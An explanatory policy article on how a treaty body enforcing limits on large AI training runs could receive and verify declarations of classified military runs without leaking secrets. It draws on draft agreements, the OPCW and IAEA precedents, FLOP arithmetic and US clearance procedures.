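# How a treaty body could receive declarations of classified AI training runs without leaking them

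## Why classified training runs are hard to declare

A training run is a computation that sets or changes an AI model's parameters, the numbers (often many billions of them) that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Developers measure a run's size in floating-point operations, or FLOP, the total number of arithmetic steps the chips perform. Larger runs have tended to produce more capable models. An outsider can estimate a run's size from facts such as the number of chips, their speed and how many days they ran, without judging what the finished model can do.

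That makes FLOP a convenient dividing line for a moratorium on large training runs. States would ban runs above a certain size, ignore small ones, and allow those in between if governments report them. Such a report is a declaration, a state's formal statement about an activity, site or stock that the treaty covers. The treaty body is the international organisation that receives and checks declarations. Earlier treaties also used declarations. The naval powers exchanged inventories of their capital ships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, and the START I arms treaty of 1991 came with a classified agreement on exchanging the coordinates and site diagrams of strategic weapons.

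Some of the runs that states would have to declare belong to armed forces and intelligence services. A classified run is one that a state protects as a national secret, wholly or in part. Suppose State A's defence ministry plans a run of 3 x 10^23 FLOP on 512 chips, each as fast as Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip that can perform about 990 trillion operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume these reach 40% of that speed. Together they would perform about 2 x 10^17 operations a second and finish in about 17 days. State B, a rival that belongs to the same treaty, wants proof that State A's declaration is true, but State A would prefer to reveal nothing to State B.

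### A draft agreement with a reporting band

What State A would owe depends on the treaty, and a detailed draft exists. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote out fifteen articles with commentary. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. Their limits on training look like this when applied to State A's 512 chips:

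| Size of run | Rule in the draft | Time on State A's chips |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No duty to report | Under 14 hours |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP (the reporting band) | Advance declaration and approval | 14 hours to 57 days |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Ban | Over 5.7 days |
| Any run above 10^24 FLOP | Ban | Over 57 days |

Post-training means further training of a model that has already been through pre-training, its first large run. The drafters also count any work on a model that existed before the agreement as post-training. They set the lower cap because states cannot recall models whose parameters are already public, and they wanted at least to stop anyone from improving those models much. So State A's run is lawful only if the ministry builds a model from scratch. Running the same chips for the same 17 days on a downloaded model would break the agreement.

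These runs are not large by industry standards. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, at 3 x 10^24 FLOP, which is ten times State A's plan and three times the ban. They concede that nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. They would have preferred to limit what models can do, but no one can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so they settled on FLOP as the available proxy.

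A separate hardware rule requires any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s to sit in a facility that its government has declared, and requires each government to update its register of chips at least every 90 days. State A's cluster is 32 times that threshold, so the treaty body would know about the building and the chips before it learned anything about the run. That leaves State A to protect only what the ministry does with them.

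Two organs would run the agreement. The Executive Council begins with two members, the United States and China, and decides only by consensus. It sets policy, appoints the Director-General and approves challenge inspections (inspections of a suspected site at another party's request). The Coalition Technical Body, under the Director-General, receives declarations, coordinates the monitoring of chips and proposes changes to the thresholds. Each council member can veto the Technical Body's decisions. An earlier version, If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, had the same training limits but a much broader government, with a conference of all parties, a council of 15 with ten elected seats, and a technical secretariat. The choice of structure matters for a classified run because a rival with a council seat would have a veto and, under the later draft's sharing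 rules, might also get to read the declaration.

State A would have to send in its declaration before the run starts, with a list of contents that reaches as far as the training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors, physically present at the site, would then have to approve the run in writing. That is a lot to ask of a defence ministry, and the drafters do ask it of defence ministries. The duty to report covers runs "conducted by the Party or any entity within its jurisdiction", and they wrote no general exemption for military or intelligence work. (Lawmakers often do. The European Union's AI Act leaves out systems that serve only military, defence or national-security purposes.)

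Two provisions soften this a little. At sites that matter for national security, the technical body may rely more on automated monitoring and give foreign inspectors less physical access. That changes how inspectors check the chips, but State A must still declare the run. The technical body may also authorise carve-outs for activities the Director-General considers safe. The examples in the text are safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Nothing rules out a military carve-out, but either of the two founding council members could block one.

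The case for leaving out an exemption is strong. Scher and colleagues name covert state-backed projects inside member countries as one of the main ways their agreement could collapse, and a ministry that never has to report would be one of the best places to hide such a project. They also count leaks of sensitive information through verification among the agreement's risks, and their commentary lists classified data among the contents of training sets that need protection from disclosure.

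### Where the politics stands

As of December 2026, no such moratorium is in force, and no state has to report a classified training run to an international body. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for the agreement they proposed did not exist. During 2026, related ideas, mostly in weaker forms, gained powerful supporters.

On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they wanted the US government's help in building the means to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. Their central request, quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), was for an international effort on the technical and governance tools "needed to deliberately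 pace the frontier of automated AI development". A trusted way to receive secret declarations would be one such tool, and it would have to be built before a treaty could depend on it.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further in November, outlining US legislation in the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2". He proposed outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training, though he opposes a general pause. According to Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, the proposals met a chilly reception outside Anthropic. They are also rules for frontier AI companies, and a domestic law of this kind gives State B no assurance about a defence ministry that trains its own model.

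Britain has the most explicitly international plan. It takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check developers' work; and AI should serve good ends and stay out of the hands of bad actors. None of the four mentions classified or military training runs. Ministers want this agreement before any dedicated British law, as *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2 December 2026) reported.

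All of this depends on Washington and Beijing, as Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) says of the British plan. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to take up pacing at their AI dialogue in September. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) doubts that goodwill would be enough, arguing that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place and that the United States should therefore be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual one.

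A moratorium may never come, but classified training runs would be hard to declare even without one. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers a more modest bargain in which the United States and China set no cap and only warn each other before any large run. Each side would most want warning of the other's military runs, which are also the runs the other would least like to describe.

### How states keep secrets

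Governments classify secrets by the harm that disclosure would do. The United States uses three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, for information whose disclosure could cause damage, serious damage or exceptionally grave damage to national security, respectively. To read a document at a given level, an official needs a clearance, which the government grants after a background check. The need-to-know rule also requires that the official need the information for their work, so an analyst with the highest clearance who works on submarines may not see the ministry's training data.

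Another rule, originator control, bars anyone who receives secret information from passing it on without the consent of the state or office that supplied it and set its secrecy level. Scher and colleagues suggest borrowing the rule for reports to their Executive Council, and note that among intelligence services it can keep information even from oversight bodies.

Classification rules assume that the owner of a secret chooses who reads it. But a declaration goes to an organisation whose staff come from many countries and hold no clearance from State A. Some may be citizens of State B. A classified run also involves several secrets, some much more sensitive than others. State A may not mind much if others learn that its ministry trains models. It will mind more if they learn about the chips and the dates, and most of all if they learn about the data, which could show what its intelligence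 services have collected. If some of the data came from an ally, State A cannot decide alone whether to disclose it.

### Two organisations with experience

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997 and has 193 parties. The If Anyone Builds It draft borrows the names of the OPCW's organs. OPCW staff conduct inspections, monitor the destruction of stockpiles and help states prepare for chemical attacks. Members had to declare their chemical weapons production facilities, 97 by Scher and colleagues' count, and have verifiably destroyed most of them. Declarations to the OPCW can contain military secrets and chemical companies' trade secrets, and the organisation has its own secrecy levels for handling them.

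The Vienna-based International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in 1957. When the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, its parties gave the agency the job of checking that civil nuclear material is not used in weapons. The IAEA now monitors more than 700 declared facilities, with over 1,400 surveillance cameras, some 400 radiation and other sensors, and more than 23,000 seals on material and equipment. Its standard agreement with states commits it to take "every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets" and other confidential information. Member governments have also given it secret intelligence, including satellite imagery and documents, for example on Iran's undeclared uranium enrichment.

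The OPCW and the IAEA have handled potentially damaging information for decades, so their procedures are worth studying. Still, State A's run fits neither precedent well. It would be military, current and lawful, and the ministry would intend to use the result. The chemical arsenals declared to the OPCW were ones that states had promised to destroy, so secrets about them lost much of their value. The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers keep their weapons programmes outside IAEA inspection.

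### Two ways to fail

A regime for declaring such runs can fail because a secret escapes. It can also fail because secrecy hides a violation.

Secrets can leak without anyone stealing a file. Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, points out that the evidence a monitor needs to confirm the size of a run (chip inventories, connections between chips, utilisation, network traffic) also reveals how quickly a state can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks lie and which sites support national-security work. Even very brief reports reveal more as they accumulate. If State A declares five runs in two years, giving only dates and totals, State B can work out the timing of the ministry's projects and compare it with satellite images, hiring and power use. State A must also worry about what State B could learn from the same records in ten years with better tools.

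A declaration can also fail by revealing too little. Suppose that State A, to protect its secrets, reveals only the number of chips, the dates and the total FLOP. Inspectors can count the chips and read the power meters, which gives them a decent check on size. At 40% utilization, 512 chips would need 57 days to reach the ban at 10^24 FLOP, and an overrun from 17 days to 57 is hard to miss. But at 3 x 10^23 FLOP, the run's legality depends on whether the ministry started from scratch or from an existing model. A power meter can't distinguish the two if the ministry continues training an old model on new text. The evidence is in the code and the starting parameters, which State A has withheld.

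To check a declaration, the treaty body may ask to see the records behind it. If State A agrees, the body can verify the declaration, but its staff will then hold material far more damaging than a date and a compute total. State A will therefore want fewer readers, perhaps three people in a locked room at the ministry. This lowers the risk of a leak, but those three people must catch every error or deception, and State B must trust their findings because it cannot repeat their work. If State B does not trust them, it will ask to have its own representative in the room.

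Daley describes a feedback loop in which fear of spying leads a state to restrict access, the restriction leaves doubt about compliance, and opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more intrusive checks, which revive the fear of spying. The argument builds on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access that reassures one side can expose the other's weaknesses. The problem is worst where forbidden and permitted activities share a building. Missile silos are big, fixed and visible from above, but inspectors have to go inside a building to learn whether a fermenter is making beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Computing clusters fall somewhere between. They are large industrial sites and fairly easy to find, but a single one may serve commercial products, permitted research and military programmes.

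Some precautions don't set off the loop. For example, a log of who opened the file, and when, discourages leaks without reducing what inspectors can see. Daley hopes for more from what he calls filterability, which means designing checks that reveal whether a state is complying without exposing the surrounding secrets, with records that let the inspected state confirm what the monitors collected and kept. An ideal instrument for State A's site would report only that the run began from scratch and stayed under 10^24 FLOP. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but Daley acknowledges that doing so for a whole regime, against a hostile state, is conjecture.

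Technology would not remove the need to bargain. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were valuable because seismology could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but they also created opportunities for espionage. Each figure was a government's judgement of how much doubt it could accept, not a seismologist's calculation. The treaty that followed that year did not cover underground tests.

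State A and State B would have to strike a similar bargain, but with much less time to apply it. A regime that discovers a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides what Daley calls "information, not a warning". The ministry's run lasts 17 days, so if it has already begun, a three-week dispute over access will end after the model is finished.

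## Deciding what the declaration must contain

State A's ministry will want to declare as little as it can, and the rules of both older organisations partly support this. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* obliges the OPCW to require "only the minimum amount of information and data necessary" to do its job promptly and efficiently, at military sites as well as civil ones. Inspectors may likewise request only what they need to fulfil their mandate, and they may not record anything they come across that is unrelated to compliance.

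*The Agency's Safeguards System* (IAEA, 1968) limited the IAEA to requesting the minimum information it needed when reviewing a plant's design. In 1972, the agency's model agreement for parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, INFCIRC/153, extended that limit to all the information the agency requests.

The minimum a declaration must contain depends on the task it serves, and INFCIRC/153 defines that task tightly. The agency must detect in good time whether a state has diverted a significant quantity of nuclear material from peaceful use. Its technical finding states how much material is unaccounted for in each accounting zone and how accurate that figure is. States therefore describe each plant's general character, purpose, capacity and location, and the flow of material through it, and they report changes in stock. Under the 1968 rules, they also reported how they used each plant. INFCIRC/153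 dropped those reports as a separate category and left the operating records with the state, for inspectors to examine. Where a plant has a commercially sensitive step, the state may ask for a special accounting zone around it, so that inspectors can measure what enters and leaves without studying the process inside.

Much of this would carry over to chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, lets a verifier check the entries, and then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. State A could ask the treaty body to treat its classified run as the sensitive step, with about 210,000 chip-hours going in and one model coming out. But the analogy fails if the treaty body needs to know whether the run started from scratch. Uranium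 in a declared plant has to end up somewhere, so weighing it can reveal a diversion, whereas chip-hours look the same whether or not the run started from scratch.

The declaration's length therefore depends on how many rules the negotiators write. A cap of 10^24 FLOP requires declaring little more than chips and dates. The lower cap on post-training requires facts about the model that training started from. A list of approved techniques requires the code, and a power to stop training when a model shows worrying abilities requires test results and the model itself. Negotiators who want short declarations should first consider which of these rules they could do without.

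### What the two drafts demand

Both versions of the draft agreement require the government to report all the training code and an estimate of the total FLOP before a run in the reporting band starts. Both also require it to let the treaty body's staff read all the data under supervision, and to provide checkpoints (saved copies of the model's parameters, including the finished set) on request.

The earlier version, on the If Anyone Builds It website, keeps the training data out of the report. Scher and colleagues moved "all training data" into the report, next to the code. They also wrote that staff may review both at the training site and that inspectors may not take away data or storage devices, so perhaps "include" only means "make available". The drafters should settle which meaning applies, because the literal one would require State A to send an intelligence archive abroad instead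 of letting staff review it on site.

The later version also adds a whitelist of approved AI techniques, and inspectors must confirm that the code uses nothing else before they sign. The draft defines methods to include everything from model architectures to data curation, so inspectors would have to read most of what the ministry's engineers wrote. The earlier version has no whitelist in its training article. It treats a run as approved if the treaty body doesn't respond within 30 days, but the body can extend that period without limit, so a 17-day run could easily wait longer for approval than it takes to complete.

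One reason to ask about techniques is that methods improve, so a model trained with 3 x 10^23 FLOP in 2028 may be much more capable than one trained with the same amount in 2025. Scher and colleagues want the treaty body to watch medium-sized runs partly so that it can notice such progress and adjust the thresholds. A body that received only FLOP totals would keep enforcing the same threshold even after models trained below it had become more capable.

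Both lists are also open-ended, which is harder to defend. Each begins with the phrase "must include, but is not limited to", and each lets the treaty body request any additional documentation about the run. The OPCW annex instead requires the organisation to specify "as precisely as possible" what information states must give it access to. Under INFCIRC/153, the IAEA can ask follow-up questions only to amplify or clarify a report, and only as far as safeguards require. A completely closed list, however, would let a cheating state design a violation that falls outside it. The IAEA's relevance test looks like the better compromise, because it allows unexpected questions and gives State A grounds to refuse irrelevant ones.

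### The possible fields

The table lists what a declaration could contain. "Rival" means State B, or anyone else to whom the information leaks.

| Field | Treaty question it answers | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Existence of the run | Has the state reported every run in the band? | That the ministry trains its own models, and how often |
| Site | Where can inspectors check? | A target for spying, sabotage or attack |
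| Chip count | How fast could this cluster reach a limit? | Military computing capacity |
| Dates | Did the report precede the run, and how long did the chips work? | The timing of a project, and perhaps of the operation it serves |
| FLOP | Is the run below the cap? | The scale of the effort; with other fields, the model's size |
| Starting point | Is this pre-training or post-training? | Whether the ministry builds its own models or adapts published ones |
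| Code | Does the run match its description? | Methods to copy and flaws to exploit |
| Data | Does re-running part of the work give the declared result? | Intelligence sources, gaps in coverage, help from allies |
| Techniques | Are all the methods on the approved list? | The direction of the ministry's research |
| Purpose | None of the numerical limits depends on it | Military plans |
| Test results | Does the model have worrying abilities? | Strengths and weaknesses of a system it may face |
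| Checkpoints | Is the trained model the declared one? | The model itself, ready to copy, use or probe |

Neither draft includes a field for the run's starting point, although the legality of State A's run depends on it. The inspectors could work it out from the code, or the treaty body could request it as additional documentation, but it would be better for the declaration to state in one line whether the run begins from random numbers or from a specified model. This would reveal little and commit State A to a claim that inspectors can later test.

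Purpose is the easiest field to leave out, because the training caps apply equally to a model that translates intercepted messages and one that picks targets. A ministry would have to explain a run's purpose only if it wanted one of the exemptions. The IAEA, by contrast, has good reason to ask for a plant's purpose, since a reactor and a fuel factory need different checks.

The ministry will be most reluctant to hand over data and checkpoints, which are also what a verifier can least do without. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a verifier re-run parts of a declared workload and check whether the results match, which requires the code, the data and saved copies of the model. It also requires a computing cluster that both sides trust not to leak, which they call "a tall order". One way to follow the minimum-information rule is for the verifier to pick a few stretches of the run at random, so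 that the ministry needs to produce only the data for those stretches. INFCIRC/153 recommends random sampling for tracking nuclear material.

The first few rows of the table cover what a state owns, and most of the rest cover how the state uses it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives a verifier a separate job for each: confirming that no hidden data centres exist, and confirming that known ones did what their owners declared. Its definition of confidentiality singles out models, data and code for protection, all of which fall under use. On that view, a state can be fairly open about its chips as long as what runs on them stays private.

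That ordering suits large commercial data centres better than it suits State A. Baker and colleagues have in mind thousands of chips working for months, in buildings too large to hide for long. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but are unsure about 1,000. State A has 512, so State B may not have known before the treaty that the site existed. At this scale, ownership is therefore a secret too. State A discloses it anyway in the separate chip register, which must list the chips' location, type, quantity and interconnections, and their serial numbers where available. The declaration of the run can then cite the register entry instead of repeating the details.

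### Working out a withheld figure

Suppose State A declares the run and its dates but leaves the FLOP total blank. State B, if it has seen the register, can fill in the blank with a pocket calculator. The draft rates an H100-equivalent at 990 x 10^12 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, the standard format in which the draft counts FLOP. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so over 17.1 days:

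512 x 990 x 10^12 x 17.1 x 86,400 = 7.5 x 10^23 FLOP

That figure is a ceiling that assumes 100% use. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method behind a widely used database of AI models, puts typical use in large training runs at 30 to 50% of the peak. This gives State B a range of 2.2 to 3.7 x 10^23 FLOP, and the true figure, 3 x 10^23, is near the middle. Epoch AI has also assumed a lower range, 15 to 35%, in a study of what companies such as MiniMax and Z.ai spent on training. If State B thinks the ministry's engineers are closer to that level, its range drops to between 1.1 and 2.6 x 10^23. Either way, State B knows the order of magnitude and that the run is too big for lawful post-training.

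If State B does not know which number format the ministry used, the upper end of its range rises from 3.7 x 10^23 to 7.5 x 10^23. Many developers now train partly in 8-bit arithmetic, which runs about twice as fast on an H100, and the draft counts each 8-bit operation in full. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic at 50% use when they calculate that 16 chips would need 7.3 days to reach the reporting band.

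The number format also matters to the treaty body. In 16-bit arithmetic, 512 chips running at peak for 17.1 days would stay below the ban at 10^24 FLOP, so the chip count and dates are enough to prove compliance with that limit. In 8-bit arithmetic, the same chips could reach 1.5 x 10^24 FLOP, so the proof also requires assuming that they ran at less than 67% of peak, which is a safe assumption by Epoch AI's figures. A declaration should therefore include a one-word entry for the format.

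Withholding the dates as well might not help much if State B can monitor the electricity supply. A cluster of 512 H100s, with its servers and cooling, draws about 0.7 megawatts at full load by Epoch AI's formula. That load could go unnoticed on a large base, but on a small one, anyone with access to the meter would learn both dates by seeing it start and then stop 17 days later.

If State A declares the exact FLOP total together with the chips and the dates, State B can divide the total by the most those chips could have performed in that time and learn that the ministry ran its cluster at 40% of peak. That figure is a measure of how good the ministry's engineers are, and no rule in the treaty depends on it. Declaring the size of the dataset alongside the total would also reveal the size of the model. A common rule of thumb, which Epoch AI uses, puts training FLOP at about six times the number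 of parameters times the number of tokens (the word fragments the model is trained on), assuming each token is used once. If the ministry reports 3 x 10^23 FLOP and a trillion tokens, the model has about 50 billion parameters. State B could then estimate what hardware the model needs to run and whether that hardware would fit on a ship or in a vehicle.

### How much a FLOP figure is worth

Anthropic provided an unplanned test of how much outsiders can do with such a figure. On 4 December 2026, its chief science officer published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported Kaplan's statement that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that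 set new performance records. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reported that his colleague Sam McCandlish said people tend to overestimate the computing power behind Anthropic's models, and that many had used far less than 10^26 FLOP.

The company had already issued a correction in early 2025, when it contacted a writer to say that its model Sonnet 3.7 did not count as a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Willison (2025) reproduced the company's note. Both times, the outside guesses had been too high.

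By the next day, outsiders were using the new bound. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the commenter Vladimir Nesov explained how it changed an earlier guess about the Opus 4 models. Nesov had assumed 3 x 10^26 FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic, or about 50,000 H100s' worth of computing. The revised guess was half as much hardware, 16-bit arithmetic, and about 450 billion parameters in use at a time instead of 650 billion. The revision rests on a chain of assumptions, and Nesov could also draw on Anthropic's prices and the newly published loss curves, whereas State B would have no price list for a military model. Still, a single upper limit changed estimates of three other things the company had not disclosed, without giving an exact figure for any model.

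The episode shows that outsiders who know neither the chips nor the dates can be wrong about a run's compute by a factor of two or more, so an official total would help them considerably. A rival that has the chip register and the dates would learn little more from the total. Keeping the FLOP figure secret from such a rival is pointless unless State A can also withhold one of the numbers used to calculate it.

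### Blurring the numbers

The most obvious remedy is for State A to declare only the size band that the run falls in. The bands could be 10^22 to 3.2 x 10^22, then up to 10^23, up to 3.2 x 10^23, and up to 10^24. Each spans a factor of about 3.2, so a declaration reveals about as much as the outside estimates that Epoch AI labels "Confident", which it expects to be right within a factor of three. Because the treaty's limits fall on band edges, the treaty body can still see which side of each limit the run is on. A band from 5 x 10^22 to 5 x 10^23 would be just as vague to a spy, but it would straddle the post-training cap, so an illegal run could share a band with a legal one.

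On its own, though, the band makes State A's position slightly worse. State B already had a range of 2.2 to 3.7 x 10^23 from the chips and dates, and the band rules out the top of that range. State A's run, at 3 x 10^23, is also only about 5% below the upper edge of its band. If the engineers achieve 43% utilization over the 17 days instead of the planned 40%, the total will exceed that edge. State A would then have to correct its declaration, and State B could infer the run's size almost exactly from the correction. A rule that lets a state declare the next band up when it is close to an edge would avoid this, except at 10^23 and 10^24, where the edges are legal limits.

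Vaguer dates conceal more. Suppose State A says only that the run will take place within a given 90-day period, the interval at which states must update the chip register. The chips could do up to 2 x 10^24 FLOP in that time at 50% use, so State B can no longer infer anything useful, but the treaty body can't either, as the last column shows.

| What State A declares | What State B can infer | Do chips and time alone rule out a run above 10^24? |
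|---|---|---|
| 512 chips and exact dates | 2.2 to 3.7 x 10^23 FLOP | Yes |
| The same, with a size band | 2.2 to 3.2 x 10^23 FLOP | Yes |
| 512 chips and a 90-day window | Anything up to 2 x 10^24 FLOP | No |
| The same, with a size band | 1 to 3.2 x 10^23 FLOP, if State A is honest | No |

(The ranges assume 16-bit arithmetic and no more than 50% use; the last column allows for perfect use.)

Instead of blurring the dates, State A could give exact ones late. The IAEA already allows a delay like this, giving states until 30 days after the end of the month in which it happened to report a change in their stock of nuclear material. Under that timetable, if State A's run started on 1 March and finished on the 18th, the report would be due on 30 April. The IAEA can tolerate the gap because the material is usually still there to weigh when inspectors arrive, but a finished model may already exist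 in a dozen copies by then. Both drafts require the report before the run begins, and any delay long enough to protect an operation would defeat that requirement. Late dates therefore make sense only for readers outside the treaty body, after someone inside it has received the exact dates in time to act.

The third remedy is to report by site, giving one total for all the runs in a quarter. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes something similar for AI companies. For every job on its chips, a company would privately log the type of chip, the time window, the owner, the code and the datasets. It would publish only the share of computing that went to each broad kind of work, perhaps every two weeks, and an auditor would check the private log against the public shares. The company would also describe perhaps 30 randomly selected projects outside capabilities research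 (the work that makes models more powerful).

Pooling hides individual runs only when a site does more than one. If the ministry's cluster does one run in the quarter, the site total is the run total. If it does six, State B cannot separate them, but the treaty body also has trouble checking compliance, because the caps apply to each run. A site with 512 chips, busy for 90 days at 40% use, performs about 1.6 x 10^24 FLOP. That total is consistent with either sixteen small lawful runs or one run well above the ban.

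The audit also has limits. Dean and Larsen argue that extra safeguards could hold the error in the accounts to about 6%, even when a company is trying to cheat. That seems good enough for their purpose of seeing roughly how a large company divides its computing power. But for State A's cluster, 6% of a year is 22 days, or 3.8 x 10^23 FLOP, so a second run larger than the declared one and nearly four times the post-training cap would fit within the margin of error.

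INFCIRC/153 suggests a narrower use of pooling. It lets states combine small amounts of material, such as laboratory samples, into a single reported change. The AI equivalent would be to allow pooling only for runs between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP. Runs of that size are within the caps whether or not they start from an existing model, so the treaty body needs to know only that none exceeded that range and that the methods were acceptable. State A's run is three times the upper limit for pooling, so it would need its own declaration.

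### What a size figure leaves out

All these remedies concern size, but Kaplan's disclosures also suggest that declarations should cover more than size. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of ability, according to Radar Digital. The difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. A treaty body that wants to know whether State A's model is dangerous will have to ask for test results, or test the model itself.

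A state could declare test results without disclosing full scores. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses secure devices, attached to AI chips, that could confirm which evaluations a developer ran, when in training it ran them, what the results were, and how much reinforcement learning took place. The developer could choose to reveal only part of this record, so State A might declare that its model stayed below an agreed danger level on an agreed test without revealing the model's score on recognising submarines. Nobody can rely on such devices yet. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years, but Baker and colleagues warned in 2025 that many such technologies still had to be built and tested against determined opponents.

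For now, State A's written declaration could fit on a page. It would cite the entry in the chip register and give the start and end dates, the number format, a size band, the starting point and the techniques by their names on the approved list. It would not include the code, data or checkpoints, though the treaty body would still need some way to examine them.

The page should also list what State A has left off it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, did something similar in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026). Anthropic let METR see confidential evidence about how much AI was speeding up the company's research, then redacted most of what METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR had kept the right to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.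 It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know where evidence is missing even though they cannot check the conclusions.

State B would be in much the same position, and a list of omissions would help it decide how much to trust the treaty body's finding. But the list itself could leak information, as METR found that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. If State A wrote that it was withholding data supplied by an allied intelligence service, State B would learn that an ally had taken part.

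## Clearing a classified run for declaration

Before State A can send even a one-page declaration abroad, its government has to agree on every line. The national authority, the office that deals with the treaty body, collects the facts. The ministry that owns the secret consents or objects. An official with the legal power to disclose information to a foreign organisation then approves the final text. If an ally supplied some of the training data, originator control lets the ally consent or object too.

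Clearing a classified run for declaration can take much longer than the training. In 2009 the United States took more than five months to turn the first batch of information into its first declaration under a new IAEA agreement, even though none of that information was classified.

### How the United States clears a nuclear declaration

The new agreement was an Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA more information and wider access than INFCIRC/153 does. The IAEA approved a model text in 1997, after the discovery that Iraq had run part of a secret weapons programme close to sites that inspectors were visiting. As a recognised nuclear power, the United States had no duty to accept a protocol. It accepted one to encourage other states to do the same, but added an exception.

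The exception is the national security exclusion, which lets the United States keep the IAEA away from activities of "direct national security significance" and from any associated places or information. The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *The Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2004) explains that the United States alone decides when to use the exclusion, through the department whose secret is at stake. *A Comparison of the Additional Protocols of the Five Nuclear Weapon States* (Uribe, Sandoval and colleagues, 2009) points out that the United States does not have to give anyone a reason.

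Congress then turned much of this discretion into a prohibition. Under the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* title, the protocol does not authorize anyone to give the IAEA classified information, and the government may not declare any current or former Defense or Energy Department site of direct national security significance. The president must also show Congress the list of sites at least 60 days before the IAEA gets it, with a reason for including each site and a certification that every agency with a security interest in a site has examined that site.

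The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 2060.03* (2019) sets out the military part of the review, and GAO's *Managing Sensitive Information* (2009), by the audit office of Congress, reconstructs the rest. The process runs roughly like this:

1. Civilian agencies collect the facts. The Energy Department covers its laboratories and weapons plants, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission covers the companies it licenses, and the Commerce Department covers other firms.
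2. A nuclear treaty manager at the Defense Department checks the proposed entries and distributes them to the armed services and other parts of the department.
3. Each of these has 60 days to approve or exclude an entry, judging by its own security needs and by what it knows of foreign intelligence threats. If it lacks the information to decide, it must exclude the entry until the information arrives.
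4. The treaty manager combines the exclusions into one list and sends it to Commerce, which compiles the declaration.
5. The State Department forwards the draft to the White House, which sends it to Congress. After the 60 days, the declaration goes to the IAEA.

The Defense Department declares none of its own activities, so its reviewers examine what other organizations plan to declare. They can remove a harmless civilian site from the declaration if it is near a military site and an inspector might see something sensitive on the way. If circumstances change, they can also withdraw a site that the United States has already declared, either for a fixed period or permanently. If officials still disagree about an inspection when the treaty's deadline arrives, the department's representatives must apply the exclusion and resolve the disagreement afterward.

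### Harmless facts that become sensitive together

The first American declaration leaked while it was being cleared. Congress received the 266-page draft in early May 2009, and the Government Printing Office had put it online by 7 May. According to GAO, the agencies had not put an American security marking on the pages. Nearly every page carried the IAEA label "Highly Confidential Safeguards Sensitive", which has no legal force in the United States, and the congressional staff who handled the document concluded that they could publish it.

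Officials thought the leak had done no apparent harm to national security, because four agencies had already checked that the draft contained nothing of direct security significance. Most of the information was public, but all the agencies that had compiled it told GAO that combining it in one document had made it sensitive.

State A's reviewers might clear a training run's chip count and then, separately, its dates, without noticing that anyone who has both can estimate the run's total FLOP. So somebody has to review the finished declaration as a whole, alongside the chip register and every earlier declaration from the same site. It would help if that person had experience estimating foreign programmes from similar fragments of information.

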